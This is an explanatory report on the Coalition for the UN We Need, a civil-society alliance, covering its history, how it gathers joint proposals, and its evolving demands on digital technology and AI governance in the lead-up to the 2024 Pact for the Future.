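# The Coalition for the UN We Need and its work on digital and AI governance

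## What the coalition is and which UN decisions it tried to influence

The Coalition for the UN We Need (C4UN) is an alliance of civil-society organisations that campaigns for reform of the United Nations. The UN uses "civil society" to mean groups that are neither governments nor companies, such as charities, faith bodies, research institutes, and women's and youth networks. C4UN grew out of a campaign around the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020. Over the next four years it lobbied governments on a series of UN agreements that led to the Pact for the Future, which the UN's 193 Member States adopted in September 2024.

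Most of the programme of the Coalition for the UN We Need (C4UN) has little to do with technology. The coalition wants to end the Security Council veto, create a parliamentary assembly at the UN and set up new international courts for corruption and the environment. Digital policy was one of seven themes in its *Interim People's Pact for the Future* (2023) and shared one of five chapters with science in its final *People's Pact for the Future* (2024). This part of the programme bears on AI because governments attached the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, data and AI, to their own Pact for the Future.

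### From anniversary campaign to coalition

The idea of using the anniversary to press for change is older than the campaign. In 2015 the Albright-Gambari Commission, backed by the Hague Institute for Global Justice and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, recommended treating 2020 as an occasion to strengthen global governance. Watt (2024) recounts in *The Pact for the Future* that the World Federalist Movement – Canada and several civil-society networks took up this recommendation and began consultations in New York in 2017. Fergus Watt ran the Canadian organisation for 36 years and became C4UN's coordinator, so his account is an insider's. World federalists want a democratic federation of the world's countries, so remaking the UN is a major part of their work.

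The campaign was called UN2020. In February 2018 World Federalist Movement – Canada (2018) named four organisations behind it: the World Federalist Movement, the Stimson Center, the global civil-society alliance CIVICUS and the Workable World Trust. They asked for a well-prepared summit in 2020, led by the General Assembly, where every Member State has a seat. A year later Democracy Without Borders (2019), which campaigns for a UN parliament, described a consortium led by the World Federalist Movement with a growing number of partners, including itself. By then the campaigners had spent two years consulting governments, UN officials and other NGOs.

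They worried that the anniversary would be only ceremonial. In June 2019 they got some encouragement from a General Assembly resolution on how to mark it. The coalition's later name echoes the theme in that resolution, "The future we want, the United Nations we need". Watt and Huffines (2020), writing as the campaign's coordinator and senior adviser, welcomed the resolution. In September 2020 governments adopted an anniversary declaration that asked the Secretary-General for proposals. This gave the campaign something to follow up, but its name would soon be out of date.

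According to Democracy Without Borders (2021), UN2020 had reached its expiry date, and its supporters chose to convert it into the Coalition for the UN We Need rather than close it. More than thirty partner organisations and networks met on 16 December 2020 to look at a new strategic plan, according to World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Next steps as 2020, the 75th anniversary year of the United Nations* (2020). The new name took effect in January 2021.

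The Coalition for the UN We Need's *Strategic Plan 2021-2023* (2020), the draft that went to that meeting, states the coalition's vision as transforming the UN system through "inclusive people-centered multilateralism", in partnership with civil society, governments and the UN itself. Multilateralism means countries working through shared institutions instead of one by one. The coalition's more modest mission is to offer an open forum where civil society, governments and the UN can promote UN renewal. The first of its five objectives is to hold governments and the UN to what they promised in the 2020 declaration. The others are to advance a rival text, the People's Declaration that civil-society groups had adopted in May 2020, to keep the coalition's network informed about reform talks, to press for civil society's inclusion at every level of UN decision-making, and to supply ideas.

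### Who runs it

Democracy Without Borders reported at the time of the relaunch that organisations could apply to join C4UN as partners, members or supporters. C4UN has a steering committee with co-chairs and a secretariat that includes the coordinator.

Watt coordinated the old campaign, UN2020, in 2020 and then the new coalition, C4UN. He signed *Broad consultations planned for the S-G's follow up to UN75 Declaration* (Watt, 2021) as C4UN's coordinator while still executive director of the World Federalist Movement – Canada. By summer 2024 he had left the director's job but was still C4UN's coordinator. Jeffery Huffines also moved from the campaign to the coalition, and was C4UN's senior adviser in September 2022.

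The co-chairs in 2021 were María Fernanda Espinosa, a former president of the UN General Assembly and a member of the Group of Women Leaders for Change and Inclusion, and Daniel Perell of the Bahá'í International Community, which represents the Bahá'í faith at the UN. Perell has worked in its UN office since 2011. He was still co-chair on 21 February 2024, when he spoke at an official consultation on the draft Pact. *A bold and visionary Pact for the Future* (Perell, 2024) contains his remarks. In February 2024, Nudhara Yusuf was the coalition's youth coordinator and also ran the Global Governance Innovation Network, a research network at the Stimson Center, according to the center's *Nudhara Yusuf Selected as a 2024 Co-Chair for United Nations Civil Society* (2024). She has since become a co-chair of C4UN.

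It is less certain who holds these posts in late 2026. The best evidence is for Yusuf. Just Security's *Nudhara Yusuf*, an undated author page that was online in June 2026, lists Yusuf as co-chair. Undated biographies of Perell differ. Global Governance Forum's *Daniel Perell* lists him as co-chair of the steering group, while Better Climate Governance's *Daniel Perell* lists him only as a member of the steering committee. He may have stepped down as co-chair and remained a member, or one biographer may have left out the title. For Watt, the last firm evidence is from summer 2024.

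### Who belongs to it, and who only shared a platform

The fullest public list of the leadership comes from Democracy Without Borders' *Ahead of UN Summit of the Future, civil society presents own proposals*, which took eight names from C4UN's website in mid-2024 and noted that there were others. Sorted by type, with two further organisations that state their own role, the confirmed participants look like this:

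| Type | Organisation | Role in C4UN |
|---|---|---|
| World federalist bodies and UN associations | World Federalist Movement – Institute for Global Policy | Member |
| | UNA-UK, the British United Nations association | Steering committee |
| Faith bodies | Bahá'í International Community | Steering committee |
| Anti-poverty networks | Global Call to Action Against Poverty; Oxfam International | Steering committee |
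| Peacebuilding networks | Global Partnership for the Prevention of Armed Conflict | Steering committee |
| Women's organisations | Group of Women Leaders for Change and Inclusion; International Alliance of Women | Steering committee |
| Policy institutes and former leaders | Stimson Center; Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government | Steering committee |

The World Federalist Movement declared its membership in a submission to the UN that also endorsed C4UN's 2023 proposals. UNA-UK mentions its steering committee seat in a list of coalitions it has joined, but gives no date for it. The Stimson Center has been involved at every stage. It backed the 2015 commission, helped found UN2020, sat on the steering committee in 2024 and employed Yusuf. None of the organisations in the table works mainly on digital policy. They work on peace, poverty, women's rights or the design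 of the UN, and took up AI as another subject the UN was about to negotiate.

Event programmes make the coalition look bigger than this. The Coalition for the UN We Need's *The Road through the Summit of the Future* (2024) lists the participants in a session at UN headquarters on 21 September 2024, including the governments of Portugal and Kenya, the UN's own communications department, Oxford and Leiden universities and several think tanks. Some of those listed, such as the Bahá'í International Community and Club de Madrid, sit on the steering committee. For the rest, the listing is evidence only of cooperation on a 75-minute event. Citizens for Global Solutions, an American world federalist group, is a borderline case. It was on the programme and describes itself in its *Strengthening the United Nations* as active in C4UN's initiatives, but it does not claim membership. The International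 Environment Forum, to which Perell belongs, calls itself a "co-sponsor" of the coalition, which is not one of the three categories for joining.

Figures for the coalition's size count those who attended or helped with a particular event. More than 30 organisations and networks came to a planning meeting in December 2020. Over 100 supporters joined an online meeting in June 2021, according to World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Coalition for the UN We Need hosts online "Global Town Hall"*. More than 100 partner organisations helped to prepare the coalition's 2023 forum in New York, but this figure does not show how many members the coalition had, because anyone could help with a forum without joining.

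The Coalition for the UN We Need's *Global Futures Forum* (2022), a draft for that forum, describes a plan to ask foundations and governments to pay for a travel fund for participants from the Global South. Everyone who could afford to come would pay their own way, and richer organisations would sponsor poorer delegates, if necessary by housing them in New York homes. The draft doesn't show how much money was raised, but the plan suggests that the coalition did not have a large budget.

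### The UN decisions, from 2020 to 2024

The sequence began with the UN75 Declaration, which world leaders adopted on 21 September 2020. Its twelve commitments cover subjects from climate and disarmament to pandemics, and the seventh is on digital cooperation. Near the end, governments asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to report back with recommendations "to advance our common agenda". This was the important line for reformers. It opened the way to something like the dedicated intergovernmental process to strengthen the UN that 49 former world leaders had called for in a letter.

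Guterres answered on 10 September 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, a report of some ninety recommendations. The two most relevant here are that world leaders should hold a Summit of the Future and agree a Global Digital Compact. A Secretary-General can propose such measures but cannot impose them. Member States passed a consensus resolution recognising the report, and the president of the General Assembly then convened five rounds of consultation on it, open to civil society as well as governments.

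The Summit of the Future took place in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024, a year after ministers met to settle its scope. Its main product was the Pact for the Future, which covers sustainable development and its financing, peace and security, science and digital cooperation, young people and future generations, and the reform of global governance. The Pact has two annexes, the Global Digital Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations.

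A small organisation would have had trouble keeping up with all this. In the 2023 interim text, C4UN counted 22 intergovernmental processes and 11 policy briefs from the Secretary-General, in addition to the declaration and the report. It called the flow of initiatives "sometimes redundant, sometimes overwhelming".

The General Assembly adopted the Pact, with the Compact attached, as a resolution. None of these texts is a treaty, so governments do not sign or ratify them, and a government that ignores one breaks a political promise but not a legal duty. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can bind its members on the UN's own budget and a few internal matters, but on nearly everything else it can only recommend. It can also create new UN bodies by resolution, under Article 22 of the Charter. C4UN relied on that power in its own proposals, arguing in the *People's Pact* that a UN parliamentary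 assembly could start with a majority vote and no change to the Charter.

### Who negotiates, and how outsiders get in

Governments negotiate these texts through their diplomats in New York. Two governments act as co-facilitators, gathering views, circulating drafts and looking for wording that everyone can accept. Germany and Namibia did this for the Pact. According to the United Nations' *Pact for the Future Zero Draft*, they held consultations on 13 December 2023 and invited written proposals from civil society and the private sector. They then released a "zero draft", the first text from which governments negotiate.

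Those talks went through five drafts under a consensus rule. Any government could propose new wording or ask to delete wording it disliked, and the International Environment Forum observed that the text grew shorter and vaguer as a result. Governments disagreed partly about the purpose of reform. In Watt's account, the United States sought to consolidate modest reforms, while a group of states mostly from the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, put development goals and the international financial system first. These states also stressed that the UN belongs to its member governments, and were wary of giving civil society a large role.

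The Coalition for the UN We Need (C4UN) spoke at consultations and submitted written comments for the zero draft, with Perell as the contact. But the co-facilitators were sifting hundreds of contributions, and no outside group had a vote. According to Democracy Without Borders, a proposal entered the draft only if a Member State put it forward and the others accepted it by consensus.

In its 2023 text, the coalition had asked for NGOs to be able to watch meetings, see the relevant documents and contribute substantive proposals. It also suggested that governments consider putting at least one civil-society and one youth representative on their national delegations, and letting one of each speak straight after the governments in every negotiation that fed into the summit. Its leaders had been less cautious in 2021, when Espinosa and Perell called civil society "the guide that dictates the way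 governments must go". By 2023 the coalition accepted that the process "is and must be Member State led".

In May 2024, the UN's communications department, C4UN and other networks hosted a conference for civil society in Nairobi (African Newspage, 2024). More than 2,000 representatives attended. Earlier that year, hundreds of groups had complained in a joint statement that negotiators were overlooking their input, and many still felt that way after the conference, according to Democracy Without Borders.

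## How the coalition turns consultations into joint demands

C4UN has no vote at the UN, so it tries to persuade diplomats with documents that many organisations support. Its method has stayed much the same since 2020. The organisers invite groups and individuals to take part, collect proposals online and in meetings, have a small team write the document, and deliver it to the people running the UN negotiation. Participants have had more say in some consultations than in others.

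### The People's Declaration, 2020

UN2020, the campaign that became C4UN, ran the first round with Together First, a movement of NGOs that want a more accountable global system. The International Environment Forum's *Civil Society Declaration for UN75* (2020) describes the plan. Daniel Perell, the lead "penholder", was in charge of the text, and a core team from the main networks supported him. They planned to call for papers on 21 February, post a first draft by 2 March, take comments for two weeks and revise it twice more before a forum at UN headquarters in late April.

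The plan also limited the declaration to a few proposals, each with "a broad consensus of support", and required at least some to be realistic enough for governments to take up in the anniversary year.

*More than a Birthday Party* (2020), from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which covers UN negotiations, reported that the pandemic moved the forum online and into May. After proposals were filtered, the UN75 People's Forum's *UN75 People's Declaration & Plan for Global Action* (2020) had three priorities: a follow-up process to reform global governance, reliable funding for the UN, and better access for civil society. Everything else went into an annex of immediate, medium-term and long-term ideas, including a UN parliamentary assembly, even though several groups in the campaign strongly favoured it.

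IISD's *UN75 People's Forum Adopts Recommendations for Strengthening Multilateralism* (2020) reports that over 600 people from 75 countries attended the forum on 14 and 15 May. World Federalist Movement – Canada's *TakeAction for May 2020* (2020) specifies that people from 75 countries registered and over 600 attended each day. The organisers handed the declaration to the president of the General Assembly on the first day and invited endorsements afterwards, so people could change the text only during the spring consultations, not at the forum.

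The timing was also awkward on the UN side. On 18 May, Muhammad-Bande (2020), the Assembly president, forwarded the declaration to the ambassadors of Qatar and Sweden, who were leading the talks on the UN75 Declaration. They had already circulated a zero draft containing twelve commitments on 14 May, so the People's Declaration could still influence the months of bargaining that followed, but not the initial draft.

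### Roundtables and a town hall, 2021

C4UN, the Stimson Center, Together First and eleven other co-sponsors next held six expert roundtables between February and May 2021 to give Guterres ideas for *Our Common Agenda*, the report he was due to publish that September. According to the Stimson Center's *Fulfilling the UN75 Declaration's Promise* (2021), each session lasted ninety minutes on Zoom, in English, and covered two of the twelve commitments. The organisers sent background readings in advance, including a five- or six-page Stimson Center memo on each commitment. A prominent figure, such as the former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, opened the session, two or three discussants followed, and then the other participants joined in. The sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

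This group was much smaller and more select than the People's Forum. The organisers put it at 25 to 30 people per session, though the list for the first session has 35 names. They include people C4UN hoped to influence, such as diplomats from eleven countries and the European Union, and the project manager for *Our Common Agenda* in the Secretary-General's office.

Participants didn't have to reach agreement. The published synthesis labels most proposals as coming "from individual participants", and sometimes includes an objection. One proposal was to upgrade the UN's Peacebuilding Commission to a Democratic Peacebuilding Council, and one participant warned that this might be too revolutionary. This format makes it easy to keep unusual ideas, but a diplomat reading the synthesis can't tell how many people backed each one. The Stimson Center then revised its memos to reflect the discussions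 and published them in its own report.

On 22 June C4UN's supporters met in an online town hall to review the results. They also heard from consultations in Africa, Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East and North Africa, and Europe and North America, as World Federalist Movement – Canada reported. The Asia-Pacific round included a separate youth consultation. In *Remarks to the Coalition for the UN We Need Global Town Hall*, Samarasinghe (2021), then UNA-UK's chief executive and a co-founder of Together First, offered personal observations, not an agreed position, on a related digital consultation and other civil-society discussions. Samarasinghe was surprised by how modest people were. Far fewer than expected wanted an all-powerful Security Council, and many saw the UN in a supporting role.

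### The Global Futures Forum and the interim text, 2023

In early 2022 the Stimson Center (2022) held a four-week online consultation, half on priorities and half on how to influence the UN. C4UN used a similar format on a larger scale a year later. Organisations could sign up online to help plan the Global Futures Forum, and were asked to attend a monthly meeting and help with the programme, recruitment and fundraising. Others could respond to open invitations such as EarthAction's *The Global Futures Forum, New Agenda for Peace and UN Summit* (2023).

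The Coalition for the UN We Need (C4UN) collected ideas mainly through seven two-week online consultations, with over 1,600 participants in all. It also drew on five regional consultations, eleven papers by 28 young researchers and activists, and eight policy briefs written within a feminist framework. In its interim text, C4UN presents the seven themes as civil society's choice, but adds that they came from the UN's existing pillars and the Secretary-General's report. The organisers' September 2022 plan had already listed five themes, including the Global Digital Compact. The UN and the organisers had therefore largely set the agenda that participants discussed.

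The Global Futures Forum followed on 20 and 21 March 2023, in New York and online. According to Democracy Without Borders, participants discussed around three dozen proposals shortlisted from the online consultations and presented the outcomes to diplomats and UN officials in one of the last sessions. Germany's ambassador gave a briefing on the preparations for the summit. The organisers set aside 22 March for meetings with governments' UN missions, then wrote the *Interim People's Pact*, which came out in May.

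C4UN says it considered hundreds of proposals. About three dozen reached the forum, and the interim text has 33 recommendations, according to Democracy Without Borders' *UN must acknowledge need of "major overhaul", civil society document says* (2023). Most of the selection therefore probably happened before the forum in New York. In describing its method, the coalition mentions no vote and no rule for choosing proposals.

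This gave some influence to the people who ran the themes. Andreas Bummel of Democracy Without Borders helped facilitate the theme on UN reform, and the interim text endorsed all three proposals he had singled out: a parliamentary assembly, a citizens' petition system and a UN envoy for civil society. Similar ideas had already come up in 2020 and 2021. Not everyone who ran a theme was satisfied with the process. Lauren Banham, who co-chaired the environmental theme, and other participants came to think it paid too little attention to enforcement by courts, which led to a separate Legal Pact for the Future.

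Counts of the forum's audience vary widely. The summary of C4UN's interim text gives over 200 people in person and 2,000 registered online, but the introduction includes the 200 in the 2,000. Another account reports over 180 people in person each day. The Baha'i International Community's *BIC and C4UN Host Hundreds for the Global Futures Forum* (2023) gives over 2,500 registered participants, while Democracy Without Borders wrote of "more than one hundred" representatives and experts. The larger figures are for registrations, so they do not show how many people watched or spoke.

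### Redrafting for the summit, 2024

C4UN organised its interim text before it knew how governments would structure theirs. When the official Pact had five chapters, the coalition rearranged its seven themes to match. Diplomats could then compare the two documents more easily, but some subjects lost their own chapter. Banham was surprised that none of the five chapters mentioned the environment by name.

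The Coalition for the UN We Need (C4UN) says "dozens of co-authors" wrote the *People's Pact*, drawing on the interim text, further reports and new consultations, including the UN Civil Society Conference in Nairobi on 9 and 10 May. The first day of the conference covered the official Pact's chapters. C4UN could collect reactions there, but the conference was a UN event with its own outcome documents, so its participants did not collectively approve the *People's Pact*.

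The last round of editing made the introduction to the *People's Pact* stronger, even though dozens of people had to find the wording acceptable. A late draft called for "a profound global conversation" about changes to the world order, while the final version calls for the changes themselves. The draft said new approaches needed "serious consideration", and the final version says they can "no longer be delayed". The final text also ties its demand for a reform timetable to Article 109 of the UN Charter, which provides for a conference to review the Charter.

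### Letters, speeches and a podcast

C4UN also uses channels that don't depend on a large consultation. The best known is the former leaders' open letter, released on 18 September 2020, three days before the UN75 Declaration. IISD's *Former World Leaders Call for Institutional Retooling* (2020) reports that UN2020 wrote and organised it with support from Club de Madrid and the Group of Women Leaders. The letter's main request, for a dedicated reform process, was close to the People's Declaration's first priority. While the campaign had relied on the number of its supporters in May, the letter relied on the rank of its signatories, who included Ban Ki-moon, Mary Robinson and Gordon Brown.

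The Elders' *A Time for Renewal* (2020) lists 49 signatories to the letter. A Xinhua report in The Financial Express' *Global call for boosting UN system amid 75th anniversary* (2020) gives 48, and the Stimson Center's synthesis of the roundtables gives 50. The letter stayed open for signature until 24 October, so a late addition might explain the fiftieth, although the Stimson Center still wrote of 49 when it announced the launch of the roundtables. C4UN and Club de Madrid organised another letter in July 2024, in which 58 signatories asked for "robust and accountable" follow-up to the summit, according to African Newspage's *SOTF* (2024).

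C4UN has to be brief in official consultations. The International Environment Forum noted that NGOs got two minutes each at one in February 2023. The coalition's written input to the Pact's zero draft covers all five chapters in six pages, mostly as lists of attitudes that should change, followed by one-line proposals. Its statement on another UN text was far more precise. In June 2023, a youth co-lead of the Global Futures Forum spoke for the Coalition for the UN We Need (2023) on the draft declaration for a summit on the Sustainable Development Goals. The speaker proposed changes to two numbered paragraphs and a new paragraph on women's rights, drawing on wording that governments had already accepted elsewhere. Diplomats can use such suggestions directly because they don't have to argue over new language.

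Partners also took the documents to national capitals. In May 2023 campaigners in Berlin presented the interim text to a German foreign office official, and Bummel gave it to the chair of the German parliament's subcommittee on the UN. Germany was a useful place to start because it was co-facilitating the summit talks.

The podcast *UN Necessary*, hosted by Nudhara Yusuf and Perell, helps listeners follow the reform debate and gives the coalition contact with insiders, but it plays no formal part in agreeing demands. Its ten episodes are conversations with people such as the UN's first assistant secretary-general for youth affairs and Jamaica's UN ambassador. Six came out before the summit, including one in which the hosts reflect on Nairobi.

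### Whom the texts speak for

C4UN has no mandate to speak for civil society as a whole, although Muhammad-Bande described the People's Declaration as "the contribution of the civil society" when he forwarded it in 2020. Participants chose to take part, which favours organisations that already follow the UN, have staff time to spare and work comfortably in English. The attendance figures also cannot be added together, because the same person could have joined an online consultation, a regional meeting and the forum.

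The coalition became more careful about whose agreement it claimed, at least in one sentence. The late draft of the *People's Pact* claimed the agreement of "a significant portion of well-informed civil society". The published version says only what "participants agree" is necessary. C4UN can defend that claim, but on the same page it still credits the co-authors with expressing civil society's "highest aspirations".

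The regional, youth and feminist work answers part of the objection, because it brought in people whom a meeting of New York NGOs would have missed. The planned travel fund for the Global South had the same aim. But inviting more kinds of people does not make them representative, and C4UN's headline figures for 2023 don't break participants down by country, age or sex. The Nairobi conference was more diverse and more candid. The UN Civil Society Conference's *ImPact for the Future Outcome Package* (2024) reports that 70 percent of participants came from Africa, 52 percent were women and 40 percent were under 35, but says that they "do not, therefore, represent all of civil society".

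Proposals lose detail when they need broad support, especially on technical subjects. A faith body, a women's organisation and an anti-poverty network can all easily support closing the digital divide. If the proposal is for a regulator with particular powers over companies, each of them may object to something in it, and few have the specialists to judge it. Drafters who need everyone's support therefore have good reason to keep the aim and leave out how to achieve it. C4UN has complained of the same problem among governments, writing in its input to the zero draft that their insistence on consensus produces "lowest common denominator decisions".

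Agreement cannot fully explain this, though. The *People's Pact* gives a detailed plan for a biennial summit on the world economy. The summit would meet during the General Assembly's opening week, bring all Member States together with the heads of the international financial institutions, and have a small secretariat under the UN's Deputy Secretary-General. A broad coalition can support a detailed plan if somebody has worked out the details beforehand. C4UN had plenty of people who could do that for UN institutions, but no known member that specialised in digital policy.

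## What the coalition asked for on digital technology and AI

C4UN's demands on digital technology changed considerably between 2020 and 2024, and its demands on AI changed the most. Five texts cover the subject, but two of them do not mention AI by name. The synthesis of the 2021 roundtables contains the most ideas about AI, but these were participants' suggestions, which C4UN had not agreed to ask for.

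| Text | Content on AI | Place in the text |
|---|---|---|
| *People's Declaration* (2020) | None, but a possible commission on media and technology | An example in the annex |
| Expert roundtables (2021) | Ideas on bias, automated decisions and international law | Participants' suggestions |
| *Interim People's Pact* (2023) | A multistakeholder forum on AI | A "next step" below the main recommendations |
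| Input to the Pact's zero draft | None, but a UN Department of Digital Governance | A one-line proposal |
| *People's Pact* (2024) | Bias in algorithms; a treaty on autonomous weapons and "regulation of artificial intelligence" | The digital and peace chapters |

### Commissions and conferences, 2020 and 2021

In 2020 the campaigners' main worry about technology was misinformation. In an annex to its declaration, the UN75 People's Forum suggested that the UN set up temporary commissions on emerging issues, such as one on media and technology to look at misinformation and "other cyberthreats", one on displaced people, and one on the concerns of young and old. The forum listed the idea among its medium-term proposals and did not say who would sit on the media and technology commission or what would happen to its findings. The declaration's main recommendations treat technology only as a tool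 the UN should use to let more people follow and join its work.

The roundtable of 29 April 2021, on the UN75 Declaration's commitment on digital cooperation, went much further. Participants included an official from the UN technology envoy's office and an advocate from Access Now, a digital rights group. They complained of discrimination by AI systems, internet shutdowns, surveillance and the monopoly power of large technology companies. According to the Stimson Center's synthesis, they proposed a new "social contract" for AI, big data and the internet, and a "Bretton Woods for Digitalization" to help develop standards for that contract. The synthesis mentions only standards, though the name suggests a founding conference and new institutions, like the 1944 conference that created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

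Another idea was a "Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance", in which governments would try to keep AI ethical and free of bias. Presumably only democracies could join, which would make it an odd fit for the UN, whose members include non-democracies. Participants also wanted universal accountability standards, and similar laws in different countries, to reduce the risks of automated decisions, such as software rejecting a claim for welfare benefits. The synthesis doesn't say who would have to answer for a wrong decision, or to whom.

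These proposals were less official than the Stimson Center's heading, "Major Recommendations", suggests. The Center left out its usual note that the proposals came from individual participants, but the digital session had the same format as the others. In an annex, the organisers chose one proposal for each of the twelve commitments, which gives a better idea of their priorities. For digital cooperation, they chose faster access to broadband, especially in rural areas. AI appears instead under international law, as one of several fields in which they wanted the law to develop faster.

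### A forum on AI, 2023

By 2023 governments were preparing to negotiate a Global Digital Compact, and the Coalition for the UN We Need devoted four of its 33 interim recommendations to it:

1. Make faster progress with the digital work the UN has already begun.
2. Give individuals more power by democratising the internet.
3. Safeguard people's rights and privacy when they are online.
4. End the digital divide, both between countries and inside them.

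C4UN wanted a "multi-stakeholder forum on the governance of AI and other emerging technologies", in which companies, civil society, academics and technical experts would take part as well as governments. The forum was meant to reduce the risks to people's freedoms, livelihoods and security. The demand appears in the lists of "next steps" that follow the recommendations, and the layout suggests that it belongs to the second one, although none of the four headings mentions AI.

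The forum would build on two existing agreements. One is the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The other is the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This was practical because governments had already accepted both texts. But both are voluntary, so the forum would have no rules to enforce.

It is also unclear who was supposed to set up the forum. C4UN's next steps mix tasks for governments with tasks for civil society, and this one begins with "provide" without naming who should do it. The forum could be a new UN body or a series of meetings that NGOs organise themselves. A UN body seems more likely, because the recommendation calls on Member States to support multistakeholder work both when writing the Compact and when carrying it out.

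AI appears in one other place in the interim text, under the digital divide. C4UN argues there that new technologies can worsen existing inequalities, so wider internet access should come with consumer protection and safeguards on the use of AI. Inequality was a natural starting point on AI for a coalition of anti-poverty, women's and faith groups.

### A department in one line

The Coalition for the UN We Need (C4UN) dropped the forum from its input to the Pact's zero draft. That input included five one-line proposals on science and technology. Three repeat the interim text with small changes: democratise the internet, protect rights and privacy online, and close the digital divide. The fourth would strengthen the STI Forum, the UN's regular meeting on science, technology and innovation, and the fifth would "establish a UN Department of Digital Governance".

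The proposed department in effect replaced the first recommendation of 2023, which was to make better use of existing UN bodies. C4UN gave no reason for the change. It also did not describe the department's tasks, staff or budget, or say how it would relate to the UN technology envoy, whose work C4UN had supported in the interim text. The input doesn't mention AI, though a department with that title would almost certainly have to deal with it.

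C4UN explained that the chapter has little on digital rules because the coalition expected the Global Digital Compact to deal with the norms for new technology. It used the chapter to argue for a different attitude to science in general.

### Data, bias and weapons, 2024

The final *People's Pact* includes neither the forum nor the department. In the digital chapter, the Coalition for the UN We Need counts generative AI among the "essential tools" for understanding the world's connected problems. It says the chapter is guided by the UNESCO recommendation and by General Assembly Resolution 78/265 on safe and trustworthy AI, which governments had adopted that March. It asks for laws that give individuals control and ownership of their data, remove bias from technology and algorithms, guarantee universal access to good internet connections, and protect people from hate speech and disinformation.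 It also wants lenders and donors to include technology and intellectual property transfers in their loans and grants, so that poorer countries can afford to adopt digital technology.

In the chapter's first recommendation, C4UN proposes a "mechanism for integrated scientific advice" on the Earth system, meaning the climate, ecosystems and the human activity that affects them. The body would track pollution, habitat destruction and breaches of environmental agreements, and turn the findings into regular risk assessments. Digital technology would help it to collect data and deliver results quickly. The proposal is different from the scientific panel on AI that governments included in the Compact, according to the United Nations' *About the Pact*. C4UN did not propose a standing scientific body for AI.

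C4UN's most concrete demand on AI, in the peace chapter, is for a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control over the use of force and regulation of artificial intelligence". The treaty would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield and require humans to make every decision to use deadly force. This demand was new in 2024. Neither the interim text nor the zero-draft input mentions autonomous weapons, although both have long lists of proposals on peace and disarmament. Even in the final text, the treaty is only part of a broader recommendation on nuclear and other weapons, and C4UN left it out of the opening summary.

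The wording has two problems. First, "regulation of artificial intelligence" probably refers to military AI, since the paragraph is about weapons, but it could mean AI in general, which would make this by far the most ambitious AI demand in the five texts. Second, C4UN would ban the battlefield use of these weapons "if not production". If armies could still build and store them, other countries would have to trust that they would not be used. Checking would be difficult, because a software update might be enough to make a human-operated drone autonomous.

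Governments were more cautious in their own Pact. According to Just Security, they left the matter to an existing group of government experts, who are to work on an instrument and "other possible measures".

### Why C4UN wanted these things

Three ideas run through the texts, and they are more convincing than the individual proposals. The first is that digital technology should be a public good, by which the Coalition for the UN We Need (C4UN) means something governments should make available to all. This leads to its demands for universal connectivity by 2030 and an end to internet shutdowns. Economists use the term more narrowly, for things like street lighting that are hard to keep anyone from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Internet access doesn't fit that definition, since providers can cut off anyone who doesn't pay. In 2023 C4UN had not worked out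 what treating the internet as a global public good would involve in practice, as its next step was to "engage in conversation" about how to do so.

Participants in the 2021 roundtable wanted more software and data to be open source, and praised the International Criminal Court's database of legal tools as an example. Free access to a legal database has few drawbacks, but openly releasing a powerful AI model is riskier because criminals can download it as easily as teachers can, and the developer cannot take it back. C4UN's texts do not discuss this trade-off.

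The second idea is that people should have the same rights online as offline. C4UN points to Articles 12 and 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on privacy and freedom of expression, and wants national and regional courts to apply them to the digital world. This argument is strong because governments accepted these rights long ago and would not need to negotiate new ones. But human rights law mainly binds governments, and companies make most digital products. For companies, C4UN relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding.

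The third idea is that people should help to shape technology. In its zero-draft input, the Coalition for the UN We Need objects to treating people as "products, customers, and consumers" and calls them "active agents in innovation". It argues that everyone has a part in producing scientific knowledge and a right to benefit from it, so those who hold knowledge have a duty to share it. ElsaMarie D'Silva, the founder of the Red Dot Foundation, told the 2021 roundtable that technology can bring sexual violence into the open where people rarely talk about it, and that a community with data on the problem can demand action from institutions. In 2024 the coalition also asked for data and tools that would give citizens early warning of disasters.

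This third idea probably explains why C4UN put the AI forum under "democratising the internet". If the people AI affects should have a say in how it develops, they need a place to give their views.

### What the demands leave open

C4UN does not say what its proposed digital bodies could require anyone to do. A UN department is part of the Secretariat, the staff who work under the Secretary-General. It can write reports, organise meetings and support negotiations, but it cannot inspect or fine a company unless governments agree to give it that power, normally by treaty. A forum would have even less authority than a department.

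C4UN proposed stronger powers for environmental bodies than for digital ones. In 2023 it called for an environmental agency with "binding, supranational authority", and in 2024 it proposed an International Court for the Environment that could issue emergency orders, start investigations and hear cases from NGOs as well as states. It also suggested taxes on currency transfers, airline tickets and the windfall profits of fossil fuel companies, but none specifically on technology companies, and it set no budget for digital governance.

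The demand for ownership of data also needs more explanation. Owners can usually sell what they own, so a poor person might sign away personal data that a privacy law would have protected. Much of the data that AI developers use also reveals information about whole groups, such as patients with the same disease. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition working for people in the Global South, wants governments to examine "community-led data stewardship", in which a community looks after its data together. Its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also raises "social licensing" for data and AI. These ideas are still broad, but they deal with control of the data used for AI, which C4UN had left to the individual.

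The largest gap concerns the risks of advanced AI. C4UN names several dangers, including bias, disinformation, cyber warfare and lethal autonomous weapons. The *People's Pact* also says in its opening pages that the "unforeseen impacts" of AI and other emerging technologies extend "existential threats to the digital sphere", but its digital chapter proposes no measures to address such threats. C4UN does not ask for tests of powerful models before release, reports of serious incidents or limits on dangerous abilities, and it does not discuss what to do if people lose control of an AI system.

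This omission looks more serious now. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told UN News (2026) that AI is approaching or surpassing human abilities in many domains, and is moving faster than scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. C4UN could not have foreseen all of this in 2023, but the subject was already before the UN. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, submitted a paper on the Compact in March 2023, the same month C4UN held its own forum in New York.

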